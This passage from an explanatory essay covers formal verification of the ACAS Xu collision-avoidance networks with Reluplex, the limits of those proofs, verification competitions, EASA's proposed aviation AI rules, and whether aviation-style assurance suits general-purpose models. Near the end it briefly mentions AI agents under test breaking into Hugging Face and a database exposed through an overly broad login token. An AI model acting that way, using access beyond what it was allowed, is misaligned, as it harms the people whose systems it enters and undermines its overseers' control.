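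Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with a guess in which some units' outputs don't match their inputs, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repeated repairs fail. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the limits it had worked out often settled the rest.

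Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks. The table gives seven of the ten.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
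| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |

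There were 171 checks across all ten properties, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. One proof about one network took 50 hours.

The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, which the researchers had also seen in simulations and planned to fix by retraining. They decided the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. Reluplex could find the conflict, but people had to decide whether the rule or the networks were wrong.

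### A safe answer is not a safe flight

Reluplex rounds its numbers to run faster, which weakens its proofs. Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding errors but acknowledge that these don't guarantee a correct result.

A larger gap is that Katz and colleagues proved statements only about the advice given at a single moment. A drone follows that advice, its position changes, and the system advises again, so each piece of advice can look sensible while the sequence leads to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had a proof that the 45 networks would prevent collisions from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's movement together and found that the system was unsafe.

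Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem then. Collision avoidance between two aircraft, with seven inputs and five possible answers, is about as small and well understood as a useful task can be, but the first set of proofs about it still missed a danger.

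### Proofs and larger networks

Before Reluplex, comparable tools could check networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is always fast, so a larger network can take enormously longer to check.

Researchers now compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The next round, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools on speed and on how well they scale, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Tools can now check networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu, at least on narrow questions such as whether a tiny change to one photograph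 can alter its label.

An open language model with 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has about a million times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000. Faster tools would also not solve the problem of stating the property to be checked. "Never report 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities about distances and angles, but nobody knows how to write "never give dangerous medical advice" as inequalities about text.

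### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to meet them. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and aims to maintain aviation's current level of safety. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) explains that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

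EASA began with the uses in which a person keeps the most control. Its guidance first covered Level 1, where AI assists a person, and then Level 2, where a person and an AI system work together. A later draft, which EASA opened for ten weeks of comments, explores more autonomous systems (Level 3) and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. The draft still had "proposed" in its title when EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Bailey reports that the November proposal also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

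Starting with assistance makes sense if the person does the work. The Tempe crash showed how poorly people supervise a system that does the work for them, so Level 2 may need more evidence about people than Level 1, even if the network is the same.

SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European body that publish aviation standards, have worked on a joint standard for learned components. It would give manufacturers an agreed way to produce evidence for certification, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. Some engineers who contributed to the paper by Delseny and colleagues belonged to EUROCAE's group. That paper considers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Approving a model that keeps learning would be much harder, because the model in the air would differ from the one the regulator examined.

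### What the caution costs

ACAS Xu illustrates the case for this approach. Its prototype networks had beaten the table on most measures in simulation, and a developer in a less strict industry might have released them. Researchers then found a fault in one network, and later a danger in the whole system, while it was still a prototype.

The harm from waiting is harder to measure because it consists of things that did not happen. A drone whose computer can't store the table may fly with a cruder system or not fly at all. Waiting does the most harm where the existing method is dangerous. Kalra and Groves could argue for imperfect driverless cars because human drivers kill so many people. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot may be safer than a surgeon. Airliners are already very safe, so a new component can save few lives but could cause many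 deaths.

At an average speed of 30 mph, American drivers have about one death for every 3 million hours on the road. Aviation's target of a billion hours between catastrophic failures is more than 300 times as long, and one such failure of an airliner can kill hundreds of people. A driverless car that met the aviation target would be a huge improvement on human drivers, but requiring it before any car could carry passengers would delay much smaller improvements that are still worth having.

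### General-purpose models

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the Washington think tank New Lines Institute, wants machine learning to meet the standard of earlier safety-critical technologies such as aircraft and nuclear power. He argues that general-purpose models currently can't, because even as their test scores keep rising, nothing guarantees that their answers will be accurate for the intended use or that the same input will always give the same answer.

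Carchidi draws on the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who compares language models with drones. Drones went through 30 years of military research and development, but companies brought generative AI to market without going through the middle stages of the technology readiness scale. Carchidi concludes that this left customers to reorganise their work around poorly understood weaknesses. He recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules.

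Waymo's record is the best evidence against requiring a guarantee before use. Nobody has proved that Waymo's learned models are safe, yet its cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. London's defence of opaque medical systems leads to the same conclusion. Carchidi could point to the limits of Waymo's record, but those limits are a reason to restrict use and collect more evidence, which can both be done without a guarantee.

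Neuro-symbolic systems may not provide the guarantees either. An explicit rule can guarantee only what someone has managed to write down, and formal proofs face the same obstacle. Rules work better around a model than inside it. For example, a narrower login token would have protected PocketOS's database, and engineers can check such a token with ordinary methods.

The aviation approach therefore applies best when a company uses a general-purpose model for one narrow job, with fixed limits on what it can do. It is poorly suited to the model itself, because a regulator would have no list of intended uses to check it against. Frequent retraining and deliberate attacks also weaken the comparison with aircraft, as they do London's comparison with drugs.

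Carchidi notes that companies have mostly kept language models out of safety-critical work so far, but this does not remove the risk during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so a rule about safety-critical uses would not have covered them. Aviation also regulates testing. A prototype needs permission before its first flight, and test pilots fly it away from cities.
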